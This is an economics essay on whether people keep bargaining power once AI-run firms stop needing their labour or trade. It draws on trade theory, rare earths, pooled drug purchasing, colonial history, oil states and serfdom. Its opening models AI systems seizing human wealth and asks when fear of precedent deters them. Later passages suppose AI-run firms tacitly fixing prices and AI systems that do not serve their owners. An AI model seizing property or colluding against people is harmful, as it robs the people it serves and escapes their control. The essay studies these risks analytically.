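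Suppose people own a fraction *h* of all wealth, and AI systems seize it and divide it in proportion to what they already have. Each AI's wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*). If the seizure also creates a probability *p* that the AI will later lose everything in the same way, then on average it ends up with

(1 − *p*) / (1 − *h*)

times its original wealth, so it gains only if *p* is smaller than *h*. When people own half of everything, seizure pays unless it adds a risk of more than 50 percent. When they own 1 percent, an added risk of 2 percent is enough to deter it. Oddly, the dilution that Millidge describes would make people's remaining property safer from seizure.

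The deterrent works only if AI systems expect others to treat the seizure as a precedent. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) objected that AI systems could limit seizures to those who produce nothing. Assadi answered that older AI systems would expect newer ones to make them obsolete too, and would then be in the same position as people. This is plausible as long as AI keeps improving and its owners can't upgrade the old systems.

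A dividing line between humans and AI would be more dangerous. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that majorities normally struggle to organize to rob a minority, because plotters risk punishment and could be among the next victims. An obvious boundary reduces both fears, since everybody on one side can expect the others to join in and nobody expects the robbery to spread. The essay therefore warns against separate laws for people and machines. Assadi also accepts that his argument fails if one AI becomes more powerful than everyone else, or if AI systems coordinate so well that they no longer need property rights among themselves.

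Fear of setting a precedent also gives owners little protection against small losses. A firm that issued 1 percent more shares every year and gave them to its AI managers would halve the old shareholders' stake in about 70 years without seizing anything.

### Claims that outlast usefulness

Owning a firm can substitute for being needed by it, since a shareholder can collect dividends from a power company that has no use for her money or labor. But she relies on someone who has a reason to make the company pay. A human-run government could do it as long as it can still enter the company's sites. Otherwise she would rely on other AI-run firms that want their own property to be secure. Ownership would then still rest on mutual dependence, but among the firms, and she would benefit only because the same rules cover her.

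Being needed also matters when people write those rules. Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, compares people in an AI economy to pensioners. Roughly 20 percent of the pay of Americans with six-figure incomes goes to the old, and they accept this because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse. He thinks people are well placed to make a similar arrangement with AI systems now, because they own the computing power, factories and power contracts. An AI-run firm could start from nothing in a desert, but it would grow faster by leasing what people already have.

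The comparison with pensioners has a weakness, because taxpayers expect to grow old themselves and pensioners can vote. AI systems might not expect to retire, and a government that no longer depended on its citizens might ignore their votes. Still, Patel's argument gives people a reason to secure their claims before the firms can do without them.

### People with few shares

Most people have very little to claim. Trammell and Patel give figures for who held US public stocks in 2023. Suppose those holdings stayed the same and AI-run firms became so productive that dividends averaged $1 million per household:

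| Households, by wealth | Share of stocks | Average dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | $54 million |
| Next 9% | 39% | $4.3 million |
| Next 40% | 6% | $150,000 |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | $20,000 |

Many households in the bottom half would get nothing, because 42 percent of Americans owned no stock in 2022. About 50 percent of the bottom half's wealth is in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a robot factory has no use for a cheap house. People in countries without big AI firms may own even less of those firms.

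A smaller share for the richest wouldn't necessarily help people who own little. According to *Where Is the Middle Class*, a study of English death and probate records from 1892 to 1992, the richest 1 percent's share of wealth fell from 73 to 20 percent, yet the median person died with almost nothing throughout the period. After 1950, wealth shifted only among the richest 30 percent.

People without shares would need somebody to give them money or capital. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they give the recipients. A basic income gives people cash, but they can influence the firms only as voters. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and can collect dividends even from a firm that moves abroad. "Universal basic capital" gives the shares to citizens themselves, who can vote at shareholder meetings, though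 the state may have to stop them from selling. The proposal that gives recipients the most control would provide each citizen with a piece of valuable equipment and a switch that could shut it down.

Mowshowitz regards any transfer to people who have neither capital nor leverage as charity. Trammell and Ho are less pessimistic, because rich countries already support many people whose labor has little market value. Wealthy taxpayers also fund the courts that punish tax cheats, so each of them has a reason to keep paying taxes. But Trammell and Ho understand why people would want a firmer guarantee than the rich continuing to police one another.

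The switch shows what such a guarantee would require. People could use it to turn off machines, much as strikers withhold their work, so the firms would depend on people again, at least until a firm found a way to disconnect it. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the switch could be immensely dangerous if done badly, and they offer it mainly to show how far control could go.

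## Whether a small group of buyers can still bargain

People with few shares and no switch would depend on the terms they could get as customers, and sales to them might by then be a tiny part of the firms' business. Suppose people earn 100, including 50 from trade with AI-run firms, and the AI-run sector earns 100,000, including 50 from the same trade. If the trade stopped, people would lose half their income and the sector would lose 0.05 percent. A sector that doubled every year would make up the loss in about six hours.

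### Gaining a lot without having leverage

Conventional models of trade between countries predict that the smaller partner can gain more, according to *It's a jungle out there* (Soo, 2017). Suppose people have to give up four crates of food for each battery they make, while AI-run firms give up only one. People order so few batteries that the firms go on making both goods for other customers, and competition keeps each battery trading for one crate. People save three crates on every battery they buy. The firms give up one crate to make a battery and receive one crate for it, so they gain nothing and would lose nothing if the orders stopped.

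This works because a small country trades too little to affect world prices, as Open University's *Big versus Small Countries and the Terms of Trade* explains. If the two sides bargain over the price instead, the small one does worse. In Soo's model, where a larger country has more bargaining power, the smaller country always ends up worse off than under free trade. Chan (1988), in *Trade negotiations in a Nash bargaining model*, found that countries relying heavily on trade generally get the worse deal.

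In the opening example, the trade creates a gain of 100, and an equal split gives each side 50. But if each side cares about the percentage change in its income, Nash's rule gives people about 43 and the sector 57. That loss is moderate, but the calculation assumes that the sector is willing to negotiate.

People would have more trouble making a threat. Brookings' *Trump’s 25% tariffs on Canada and Mexico will be a blow* (2025) simulated a 25 percent US tariff on both countries. The tariff reduced growth by about 0.25 percentage points in the US and about 1.15 in Canada and Mexico. If Canada and Mexico retaliated with the same tariff, the US loss rose to just over 0.3 points and theirs to more than 3. The economists Evenett and Muendler likewise estimated that retaliation would cost Canadian and Mexican workers about 3 percent of their real income, and American workers about half a percent.

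Canada retaliated anyway when trade talks collapsed in August 2026. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, promised to match the new US tariffs "dollar for dollar". In *The Real Cost of the U.S.-Canada Trade Breakdown*, Setser (2026) put the direct cost of the US tariffs to the United States at $10 billion. That is less than 0.05% of US GDP, about the same share as in the opening example.

A small group can hold out if it can supply most of its own needs. Canada could refuse because it depends on the United States less than it seems to. About 75 percent of its exports go there, but many of them contain imported parts. Ciuriak and Samson calculate in *Smaller Than Advertised* that Canada's own contribution to these exports is about 15 percent of its GDP. Canadians themselves use about 80 percent of what they produce. The worst trade wars that forecasters simulated would lower Canada's GDP by about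 2 percent, whereas people in the opening example would lose 50 percent.

The large side's loss can also be hard to judge from its share of trade. Americans spend about 8 cents of every dollar on imports, but estimates of what they would lose without imports range from 2 to 8 percent of GDP, depending on how hard the missing goods are to replace, according to Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare in *The US Gains from Trade*. If people supply something that AI-run firms can't do without, 0.05 percent may greatly understate what the firms would lose.

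### When a small input commands a high price

The English economist Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), worked out when the suppliers of one input can charge a great deal for it. His example was a strike by plasterers. Builders want plasterers only because people want houses, so Marshall called this kind of demand "derived". He listed four conditions under which a shortage of an input can raise its price very sharply:

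1. The input is essential or nearly so, and no good substitute is available at a moderate price.
2. Customers will pay much more for the final product rather than go without it.
3. The input makes up only a small part of the product's cost.
4. The suppliers of other inputs accept much less when production falls. Bricklayers who can't find other work may take lower wages, for example, which leaves more money for the plasterers.

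The third condition makes people's small share of the economy an advantage. If plastering is 4 percent of the cost of a house, a 50 percent raise for plasterers adds only 2 percent to the cost. If AI-run firms spend 0.05 percent of their budget on human work, doubling everyone's pay would raise their costs by only 0.05 percent.

John Hicks showed in 1932 that this condition doesn't always hold. Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, give a simple version of his formula for the case where firms can buy as much of the other inputs as they like at a fixed price:

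λ = σ + (η − σ)κ

Here *λ* is the percentage by which firms cut their purchases of an input when its price rises by 1 percent, so its suppliers want *λ* to be low. The input's share of costs is *κ*. How easily firms can switch to other inputs is *σ*, and *η* is the percentage by which sales of the final product fall when its price rises by 1 percent. With *η* set at 1, the formula gives:

| How easily firms can replace the input | λ if it is 1% of costs | λ if it is 50% of costs |
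|---|---|---|
| Hard (σ = 0.1) | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Easy (σ = 2) | 1.99 | 1.50 |

A small share helps the suppliers in the first row and hurts them in the second. Peirson (1988), in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*, states the general rule that a small share is an advantage only if customers can give up the final product more easily than firms can replace the input. When the share is close to zero, *λ* is almost equal to *σ*. The bargaining power of people who supply 0.05 percent of what AI-run firms use would therefore depend almost entirely on how easily the firms could replace them.

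Chirinko and Mallick also corrected Hicks, who had treated an input's share of costs as fixed. If firms can't replace an input, its share grows as its price rises. An input that makes up 0.05 percent of costs would grow to about a third if its price rose a thousandfold and firms kept buying the same amount. Its suppliers would then no longer have the advantage of being a small part of their customers' costs.

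### The cost of a substitute

Marshall wrote that substitution tempers the "tyranny" of an essential input. Suppose AI-run firms would lose 20,000 a year without repairs that only people can currently do. If nothing could ever replace the repairers, the firms would pay them almost that much. But suppose the firms could develop a repair robot for 1,000 and run it for 20 a year. At 10 percent interest, the 1,000 costs them 100 a year, so in the long run they would pay people at most 120 a year.

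People could charge more while the firms were developing the robot, but a high price would give the firms a reason to start. Once the robot exists, the firms have already spent the 1,000, and the most they would pay people falls to 20. Growth also lowers the limit, because firms that needed ten times as many repairs could spread the development cost over all of them. The most they would pay for the original amount of work would then fall from 120 to 30.

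China's control of rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and engines, shows both the power and the limits of a small input. The industry brings in about $50 billion a year, but industries worth trillions rely on it, according to Fortune (2025). China does about 70 percent of the mining and nearly 90 percent of the processing.

In 2010, after a territorial dispute with Japan, China tightened its limits on rare earth exports. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that prices outside China rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level and stayed high for about five years. Carmakers and electronics companies began to look for designs that needed less of these metals. Patents for such technology surged, and foreign industries that used a lot of rare earths increased their exports faster than other industries did. In the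 paper's model, innovation spared other countries almost all of the loss they would otherwise have had, and it reduced what China could charge them.

Yet the metals gave China leverage again fifteen years later. In April 2025 it restricted exports of some rare earths and magnets, and within weeks carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan reported shortages. The US government quickly negotiated a truce. According to *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, China's exports to the United States of yttrium, which protects jet engines from heat, fell from 333 tons in the eight months before the restrictions to 17 tons in the eight months after. The US government has committed more than $7.3 billion to new supplies, but in 2025 American production still covered only a third of American use. *China extends pause on rare earth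 export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald 2026) reports that China extended its pause on the restrictions on November 9, 2026, by only two months.

China's leverage may have lasted partly because rare earths became cheap again. China relaxed its limits in 2015, and its overproduction has held prices down, so the US government had to guarantee an American mining company a minimum price for ten years. In the repair example, people who supplied an essential input to AI-run firms might likewise keep their position for a long time by charging 110 a year, but they would probably lose it soon if they charged 5,000.

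But a single government controls China's exports, while millions of separate owners and workers might supply what AI-run firms need. AI-run firms might also develop substitutes much faster than carmakers did after 2010.

Canada's experience is closer to that of a small group of people. When the United States put tariffs on Canadian goods, it soon exempted potash, a fertilizer ingredient, because American farmers had no other good source. Aluminum imports stalled when the tariff reached 50 percent but later resumed because American smelters couldn't fill the gap. Setser adds that new smelters can't compete with big data-center companies for electricity. AI companies' demand for power has therefore helped Canadian aluminum producers keep their leverage.

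### Competition protects people who have no leverage

The sector's loss of 0.05 percent is an average. Suppose the sector has 1,000 firms, each with an income of 100, and only ten of them trade with people. If people stopped trading, each of those ten would lose 5 percent of its income, so they would have good reason to keep their human customers.

Competition can protect people even if no firm needs their business. Suppose it costs 60 a year to supply a household with electricity, including a normal profit, and the household would pay up to 200 rather than go without. If many firms compete, the price settles at about 60 and the household is 140 better off. The household has no leverage, because a firm that lost its business could earn the same normal profit elsewhere, but a firm that asked for 100 would lose the household to a rival.

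If all the firms merged, the new company could charge this household almost 200. The household would want electricity as much as before, and the cost of supplying it would be the same, but the household couldn't buy from anyone else. The merger would also make human customers less important to the seller, because the trade that was worth 5 percent of income to each of ten firms would be worth 0.05 percent to the merged company.

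The firms could get the same result without merging by all keeping their prices high. Suppose ten firms share the extra profit of 140 from each household, so each gets 14 a year. A firm that slightly undercuts the others can take the whole 140 until they respond. It gains ten years' worth of its usual share if they take a year to notice, but only ten days' worth if they notice within a day, and then it loses its 14 a year for good. AI-run firms that constantly watched one another's prices could therefore find it easier than human managers to keep prices high, perhaps without discussing it.

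Competition also can't protect people from rising costs. If data centers offer 150 for the electricity a household uses, even competing suppliers will charge the household 150.

### Buying together

A household that refuses to pay 200 for electricity goes without power, while the company loses very little. Households can threaten the company only if they act together, and each is tempted to give in, as are the towns that might turn away data centers.

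Governments and health agencies have partly solved this problem by buying medicines jointly. Wang and Zahur (2024), in *Procurement Institutions and Essential Drug Supply in Low and Middle-Income Countries*, studied purchases by 106 countries from 2007 to 2017, mostly of drugs for HIV, malaria and tuberculosis. They compared the prices a country paid for the same drug when it bought in different ways. Ordering through the Global Fund, which combines orders from many countries, cut the price by about 30 percent compared with buying directly from manufacturers, and ordering through United Nations agencies cut it by 23 percent. The savings were smaller, at 20 and 13 percent, when they analyzed individual orders instead of yearly averages.

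Prices were about 10 percent lower when buyers pooled drug orders within a single country, but that difference could be due to chance. Pooling across countries helped small buyers most and worked best when few companies made the drug. Dubois, Lefouili and Straub (2020) found in *Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries* that central purchasing in seven countries also lowered prices, but by less when there were few sellers. Buyers may therefore need to cooperate across borders when they face few suppliers.

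South Africa has cut the price it pays for HIV treatment by 68 percent since 2011 through national purchasing, according to Health Policy Watch. This is weaker evidence because the figure doesn't separate the effect of joint purchasing from other reasons the price fell.

Wang and Zahur explain that joint purchasing doesn't always lower prices, for a reason that matters for AI-run suppliers. It can lower them when each additional order costs the supplier more to fill. Suppose two towns each value an order at 20. The company can fill one order at a cost of 4, but the second costs it 10 because it has to use older machines. If each town bargains alone, the company treats its order as the expensive second one, and an equal split sets the price at 15, halfway between 10 and 20. If the towns bargain together, the two orders are worth 40 to them and cost the company 14, so an equal split sets the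 total price at 27, or 13.5 each.

If the first order costs 10 and the second only 4, each town pays 12 if they buy separately and 13.5 if they buy together, so they do better separately. If both orders cost 7, each town pays 13.5 either way. An AI-run sector that made only 0.05 percent of its sales to people would probably be close to the second case, since such small orders would hardly change its costs. People could still gain from buying together if it let them negotiate instead of accepting a posted price, or made several suppliers compete for one large contract.

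The drug buyers also had an advantage that electricity customers may lack, because their suppliers, like the bakery, made something that machines don't buy. Joint purchasing is therefore more promising for medicine and food than for electricity or steel.

Boycotts are harder to organize, because nobody can make the buyers take part. In 2023, US sales of Bud Light fell by about a quarter when conservative customers objected to a promotion with a transgender influencer. They could easily switch to another beer. In Montgomery, Alabama, Black residents made up about three quarters of bus riders. To protest segregation, they refused to ride for 381 days in 1955 and 1956, and had to walk or share cars instead. After about five months, the boycott had persuaded the bus company to stop enforcing segregation, but the city took the company to court, and the boycott ended only after the US Supreme Court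 had ruled against segregation on the buses.

Public buyers can boycott more easily, since a few officials decide for everyone. But a boycott that hurts a stronger party enough to be noticed can also provoke it. When Canada's provincial liquor stores stopped buying American alcohol in response to US tariffs, the US government didn't give in. It treated the ban as discrimination against American goods and used it to justify the new tariffs of 2026.

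### When people would keep their bargaining power

Human-run buyers could still bargain with AI-run suppliers as a small group, but they would need several things at once:

- **Something the suppliers would miss.** This could be an essential input, or it could be their custom if the supplier makes goods that only people use and can't easily switch to other work.
- **A moderate price.** What people ask for has to cost the suppliers less than replacing them would. This limit will fall as AI gets better at developing substitutes.
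- **A way to refuse together.** A public agency that buys for everyone is more reliable than a voluntary boycott, provided it still answers to the people it buys for.
- **The means to hold out.** A town with its own food and generators can wait for a better offer, while one that has sold its farmland may have to accept the first.

People who lacked these things could still get good terms from suppliers that competed for their money. They would then depend on governments to block mergers and punish price-fixing, and on AI-run firms to obey the law.

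## What happened to people whose trade or labor was no longer needed

For more than a century, the Native nations around the Great Lakes bargained successfully with France and Britain because they had furs to sell and warriors to offer, and neither empire could hold the region without their help. Then the newcomers began to want land more than furs, and the nations lost most of their land within a few decades. Kulveit and colleagues fear a similar loss of influence once AI makes people dispensable. Several historical cases can help test whether people lose influence when they are no longer needed, though other things usually changed at the same time.

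### From furs to land

*The Middle Ground* (White 1991) describes the country upriver from Montreal between 1650 and 1815. Whites there "could neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them", because they needed them as allies, trading partners and good neighbors. The two sides developed shared customs, often by misunderstanding each other in useful ways. For instance, French officials called themselves "fathers" to their allies, who expected a father to give presents and settle quarrels, not to give orders. The historian David Nichols, whose book was reviewed in *La Vie des idées*, thinks the alliance worked much to the Native side's advantage.

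White lists a rough balance of power, as well as trade, among the conditions for this. Neither side was strong enough to force the other, and events in the 1760s suggest that this mattered at least as much as trade. After Britain conquered French Canada, the Native nations no longer had a rival empire to turn to, and the British commander, Jeffrey Amherst, cut back the customary presents. In 1763, warriors from many nations, including the Odawa leader Pontiac, took eight British forts. The British then went back to presents and diplomacy, not because they needed more furs but because they had learned that ignoring the people who supplied them could provoke attacks.

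Traders needed the hunters to supply furs, but settlers who farmed could gain land by driving them away. Census takers counted about 45,000 settlers in Ohio in 1800 and 581,000 in 1820. By then Britain had also stopped backing its Native allies against the United States. White dates the end of the middle ground to when Native people could no longer force whites to deal with them on shared terms.

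The price of the land shows that owning something valuable helps little if the owner can't refuse to give it up. In 1795, after an American army had defeated a coalition of Native nations, the US government obtained about two thirds of present-day Ohio for goods worth $20,000, plus $9,500 worth a year. The next year Congress set the minimum price of public land at $2 an acre. At that price, $20,000 would have bought 10,000 acres out of roughly 17 million. Murphy's ore owners could charge AI-run firms for their ore only because he assumed that the firms needed the owners' permission to take it.

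The case fits the idea that influence depends on being needed, but it fits the idea that influence depends on armed strength just as well, and the war of 1763 supports the second idea.

### When people stop learning

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) also looks to colonialism, calling the devastation of indigenous societies the closest parallel to the worst outcome he can foresee from AI. He considers that outcome unlikely but possible. He focuses more on lost skills than on lost trade. Colonial governments took land and children and suppressed rituals and traditional work, and many communities then lost the ability to support themselves as they had for thousands of years.

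Carvalho thinks AI could do similar damage without anyone intending it. Suppose a program improves from beating half of all human programmers to beating 85 percent, as one did between two versions. A student who reads about it has less reason to learn to code. If enough students give up, the next group of programmers will be weaker, and the same program might beat 95 percent of them without having improved. Younger students then have fewer skilled people to learn from.

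The colonial evidence for this is weak because conquerors destroyed those skills by force, whereas Carvalho's students lose interest. He also reports a counterexample from the board game Go. After a program beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, human players studied its moves and changed how they played. In 2023, a human beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses.

Lost skills would matter a great deal to people whom AI-run suppliers had stopped serving. In the model by Cai and colleagues, and in Restrepo's zone without AI, such people can still trade with one another, but that would require some of them to know how to do necessary work, such as growing wheat or fixing pumps.

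Carvalho also worries that the rich could stop needing other people. Today a family that owns a car factory sells cars to pay for food, cooks and gardeners, and the government taxes the profits, the wages and the purchases. The family could instead convert the factory to make robots that farm, cook and garden for it. It would then sell nothing and employ nobody, leaving the government no transactions to tax. Even a feudal lord needed a blacksmith, a steward and peasants. Carvalho expects that a ruling class with no such needs would dismantle public schools, health care and pensions. Oil-rich countries provide some evidence on this, since their rulers can pay for a government without taxing many people.

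### Rulers who don't need taxpayers

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy score from 0 to 10. He tested whether a country's oil exports predicted its score five years later, after allowing for its income, its earlier score, the size of its Muslim population and whether it belonged to a group of mostly rich Western countries. Each percentage point of GDP that came from oil exports lowered the predicted score by about 0.035. A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait, where oil exports were about 45 percent of GDP, would therefore lose roughly 1.5 points.

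Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. Ross had expected this, because farming employs many people and the money goes mostly to private sellers, while an oil field needs few workers and its income can go straight to the government. This difference supports the link between need and influence. However, when he accounted for how much each government raised from ordinary taxes, the effect of oil shrank by only 17 percent, and oil money can also buy support or pay for police.

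Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that no list of variables captures. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself over time, a method known as fixed effects. Ross mentioned in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he did this.

In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo extended that approach with data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for oil or minerals to hold democracy back. They also followed 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that in 45 of them the resources had helped democracy or made no difference.

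Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, went through the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Most of those two centuries of data are little help in judging oil's effect, because no country produced $100 worth per person until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, seven big Western companies also kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the industry or forced better terms. When they allowed oil's effect to differ before and after about 1980, Andersen and Ross found that oil strongly hindered democracy in the later period, even when they compared each country only with itself over time.

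Simple counts show the same break, with countries with and without significant oil becoming democratic at almost exactly the same rate between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it. Andersen and Ross also objected to the tally of 53 countries because, although many oil states became more democratic, countries without oil moved further and faster.

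Oil was valuable in both periods, but in the second it gave many more rulers an income that didn't depend on their own people. This is about as good a before-and-after comparison as history provides, but the timing isn't conclusive, because democracy was also spreading through Latin America and Eastern Europe in those years for reasons unrelated to oil. In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson note that researchers still disagree about whether oil harms democracy in general, though they see substantial evidence that it helps dictatorships stay in power.

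If oil money makes rulers less responsive to their people, losing it should make them more responsive. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tested this in 36 countries whose output had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Much of the world was also becoming more democratic, so it is better to measure their gain against the trend among these producers. That gain was about 9 points out of 100 after 15 years, and about 13 among countries that peaked after 1980.

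Government revenue fell by about 10 percent of GDP in the decade after the peak, while protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. A ruler who runs short of oil money needs taxpayers more, but also has less to spend on keeping the army loyal. The study can't separate these two effects, and the difference matters for AI because a ruler short of money might still be able to ignore protesters if AI-run police and soldiers were cheap.

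### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this research to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from 2025. They argue that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people bring in money as taxpayers, workers or customers, and because they can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would lose the first reason. They think the effect could be worse than with oil. Oil runs out, so rulers have some reason to educate people for other industries, but AI won't run out, and it could replace the officials and soldiers that oil states still need.

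Results have varied widely even among countries with oil. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had slightly over $8,000 a year per person in resource income and had each been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109.

Eibl and Hertog (2024) argue in *From Rents to Welfare* that oil-rich rulers spend generously on welfare when they fear being overthrown. Oman's rulers, for example, set out to win people over when they faced an armed rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s. Drago and Laine doubt that threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones, and add that a regime that gives in out of fear can take everything back later.

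Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen, and Norwegians didn't have to rebel to get it. They already had a stable democracy and honest officials when they found oil. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo, another of its examples, differ in too many ways for the contrast to prove much about institutions. But Masi and Ricciuti, in *Oil discoveries and democracy*, found that the effect of a discovery varied between countries. In Drago and Laine's summary of that study, most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

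Most of the research on oil is about why dictatorships last, so it is weaker evidence on whether democracies would collapse. Ross's model also predicts much smaller effects in richer countries. In a country of 20 million people, it predicts that a discovery worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score by 0.93 if average income is $800 a year, but by only 0.16 if it is $8,000. Guyana may be a more recent example of resilience. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find that the country's huge oil discovery has not fundamentally changed its politics.

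Another difference is who collects the money. Oil began to hinder democracy when governments took the profits from private companies. If AI companies keep most of their profits, governments may still need other taxpayers, at least while other people have something to tax. Governments that tax AI-run firms heavily would come to resemble oil states, but such taxes are also the usual proposal for supporting people who lose their wages. The evidence from oil suggests that voters need firm control of the government before the money arrives, not that the taxes are a bad idea.

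Oil states also sell mostly to foreigners, who are human customers with money of their own. A closed machine economy would have no human buyers, so it would be much more independent of people than Kuwait has ever been.

### Needed, and therefore forced to stay

*Labor Markets After the Black Death* (Peters, 2010) estimates that the plague killed more than half of all Europeans between 1346 and 1353. Workers became scarce. In western Europe, peasants gained bargaining power, and serfdom, the system that bound them to a lord's land, died out. By the mid-1400s, English laborers' wages bought roughly twice as much, even though Parliament had passed a law in 1351 to hold pay at its level before the plague. In eastern Europe, landlords cooperated to keep peasants from leaving, and serfdom became harsher over the following centuries.

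The economist Evsey Domar explained in 1970 why being needed can be dangerous. Where good land is free, a peasant can farm for himself. To hire him, a landlord must offer about as much as the peasant could grow on his own, which leaves the landlord with nothing. Landowners who want to live without working must therefore stop peasants from leaving. *Contagious Coercion* (2023), a study of plagues and serfdom in the Baltics, recounts how this became a famous explanation for serfdom in eastern Europe. It also gives the historian Robert Brenner's reply that western Europe lost a comparable share of its people, yet coercion declined there.

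*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model in which both can happen. Employers can spend money on force, which the paper calls "guns", to make refusing a job worse for the worker. In the bargaining formula, this spending lowers the worker's fallback.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that guards cost a landlord 30 a year for each peasant and let him force the peasant to grow 20 more sacks of grain. If a sack sells for 1, the extra grain brings in only 20, so the guards aren't worth their cost. If a shortage of workers makes grain scarce and the price doubles, the extra sacks bring in 40 and force becomes profitable. But suppose the shortage also leads a nearby town to welcome runaways. A peasant who can leave will put up with less, so the guards may get only 10 more sacks out of him, worth 20, and the landlord does better without them.

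Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that scarcer labor leads to more coercion only if it raises the price of what workers produce by more than it improves their alternatives. The same plague could therefore have opposite results, but this doesn't prove that towns made the difference. Peters emphasizes collusion among landlords. English employers tried to collude too, through the law of 1351, but many of them broke it because they needed workers at harvest.

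Marshall's plasterers could demand high wages because nobody could force them to plaster. If AI-run firms depended on a few thousand human repairers, the repairers might become rich, or debts or contracts that ban them from working for anyone else might tie them to one employer. The outcome would depend on whether they could leave and whether courts would let them. A supplier with no use for human labor has no reason to force anyone to work, but it might still want people's land, as the settlers did.

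### Kept without being needed

Pensioners seem to contradict the claim that influence depends on being needed. Most no longer work, and they cost governments a great deal, yet politicians treat them with care. About 75 percent of American citizens aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with 48 percent of those under 25. When Congress raised the retirement age for a full Social Security pension from 65 to 67 in 1983, it spared everyone over 45.

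The law protects these pensions less than many people think. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right in future Social Security benefits, so Congress can change them. Pensioners are protected mostly because elected officials need their votes. Greek pensioners could vote too, but after 2010 their government also needed emergency loans. The lenders demanded budget savings, and the government cut pensions repeatedly.

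Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, whether or not they contribute to the oil industry. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year, ruling that the dividend has to compete for funds in the annual budget like other spending.

Societies also support people who have few votes or none, such as young children and people with severe disabilities, so votes can't be the whole explanation. Relatives speak for them, and many other people think it would be wrong to abandon them. These protections failed in Nazi Germany, which murdered around 250,000 people with disabilities after its propaganda had portrayed them as a burden. When Bishop Clemens von Galen denounced the killings from the pulpit in 1941, Hitler halted the gassings, though doctors went on killing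 patients by other means. The regime was at war and needed the Catholics who were listening to Galen, even though it didn't need the victims.

### When no human is needed

Being needed gives people influence if they can also refuse, and people who aren't needed can keep their influence if they control an institution that the powerful still obey. Eastern serfs were needed but had little influence, while Norwegians kept theirs after oil made their government less reliant on taxing them. These cases are exceptions to the original claim if being needed means that others would lose something valuable if trade stopped. Exceptions are harder to find if dependence also includes officials needing pensioners' votes and Oman's rulers needing peace from their subjects, but it then covers every way of affecting someone powerful.

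All of these institutions were run by people whom somebody needed. Pensioners rely on younger officials to count their votes and younger workers to pay taxes. A dictator with plenty of oil still has to keep his soldiers loyal, and soldiers have sometimes refused to shoot their neighbors. If AI systems did all of this work, people who weren't needed would have no relatives or friends in those jobs to speak for them. None of the historical cases tests that situation.

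AI-run suppliers would also lack some of the ties that softened earlier conflicts, such as marriage. French traders married into Native families, and their children belonged to both sides. AI-run suppliers may also act much faster than settlers could. The Great Lakes nations had about a century and a half to learn how Europeans behaved, and even that was not enough time.

People are still choosing the goals of the AI systems that may one day run their suppliers, whereas the Great Lakes nations had no say in what the settlers wanted. If Christiano is right that such systems can faithfully serve their owners, a town's position will depend mostly on who those owners are and whether voters can tax them, as in Norway. If he is wrong, the town will face systems more like the settlers, who wanted the land but did not need the people living on it.
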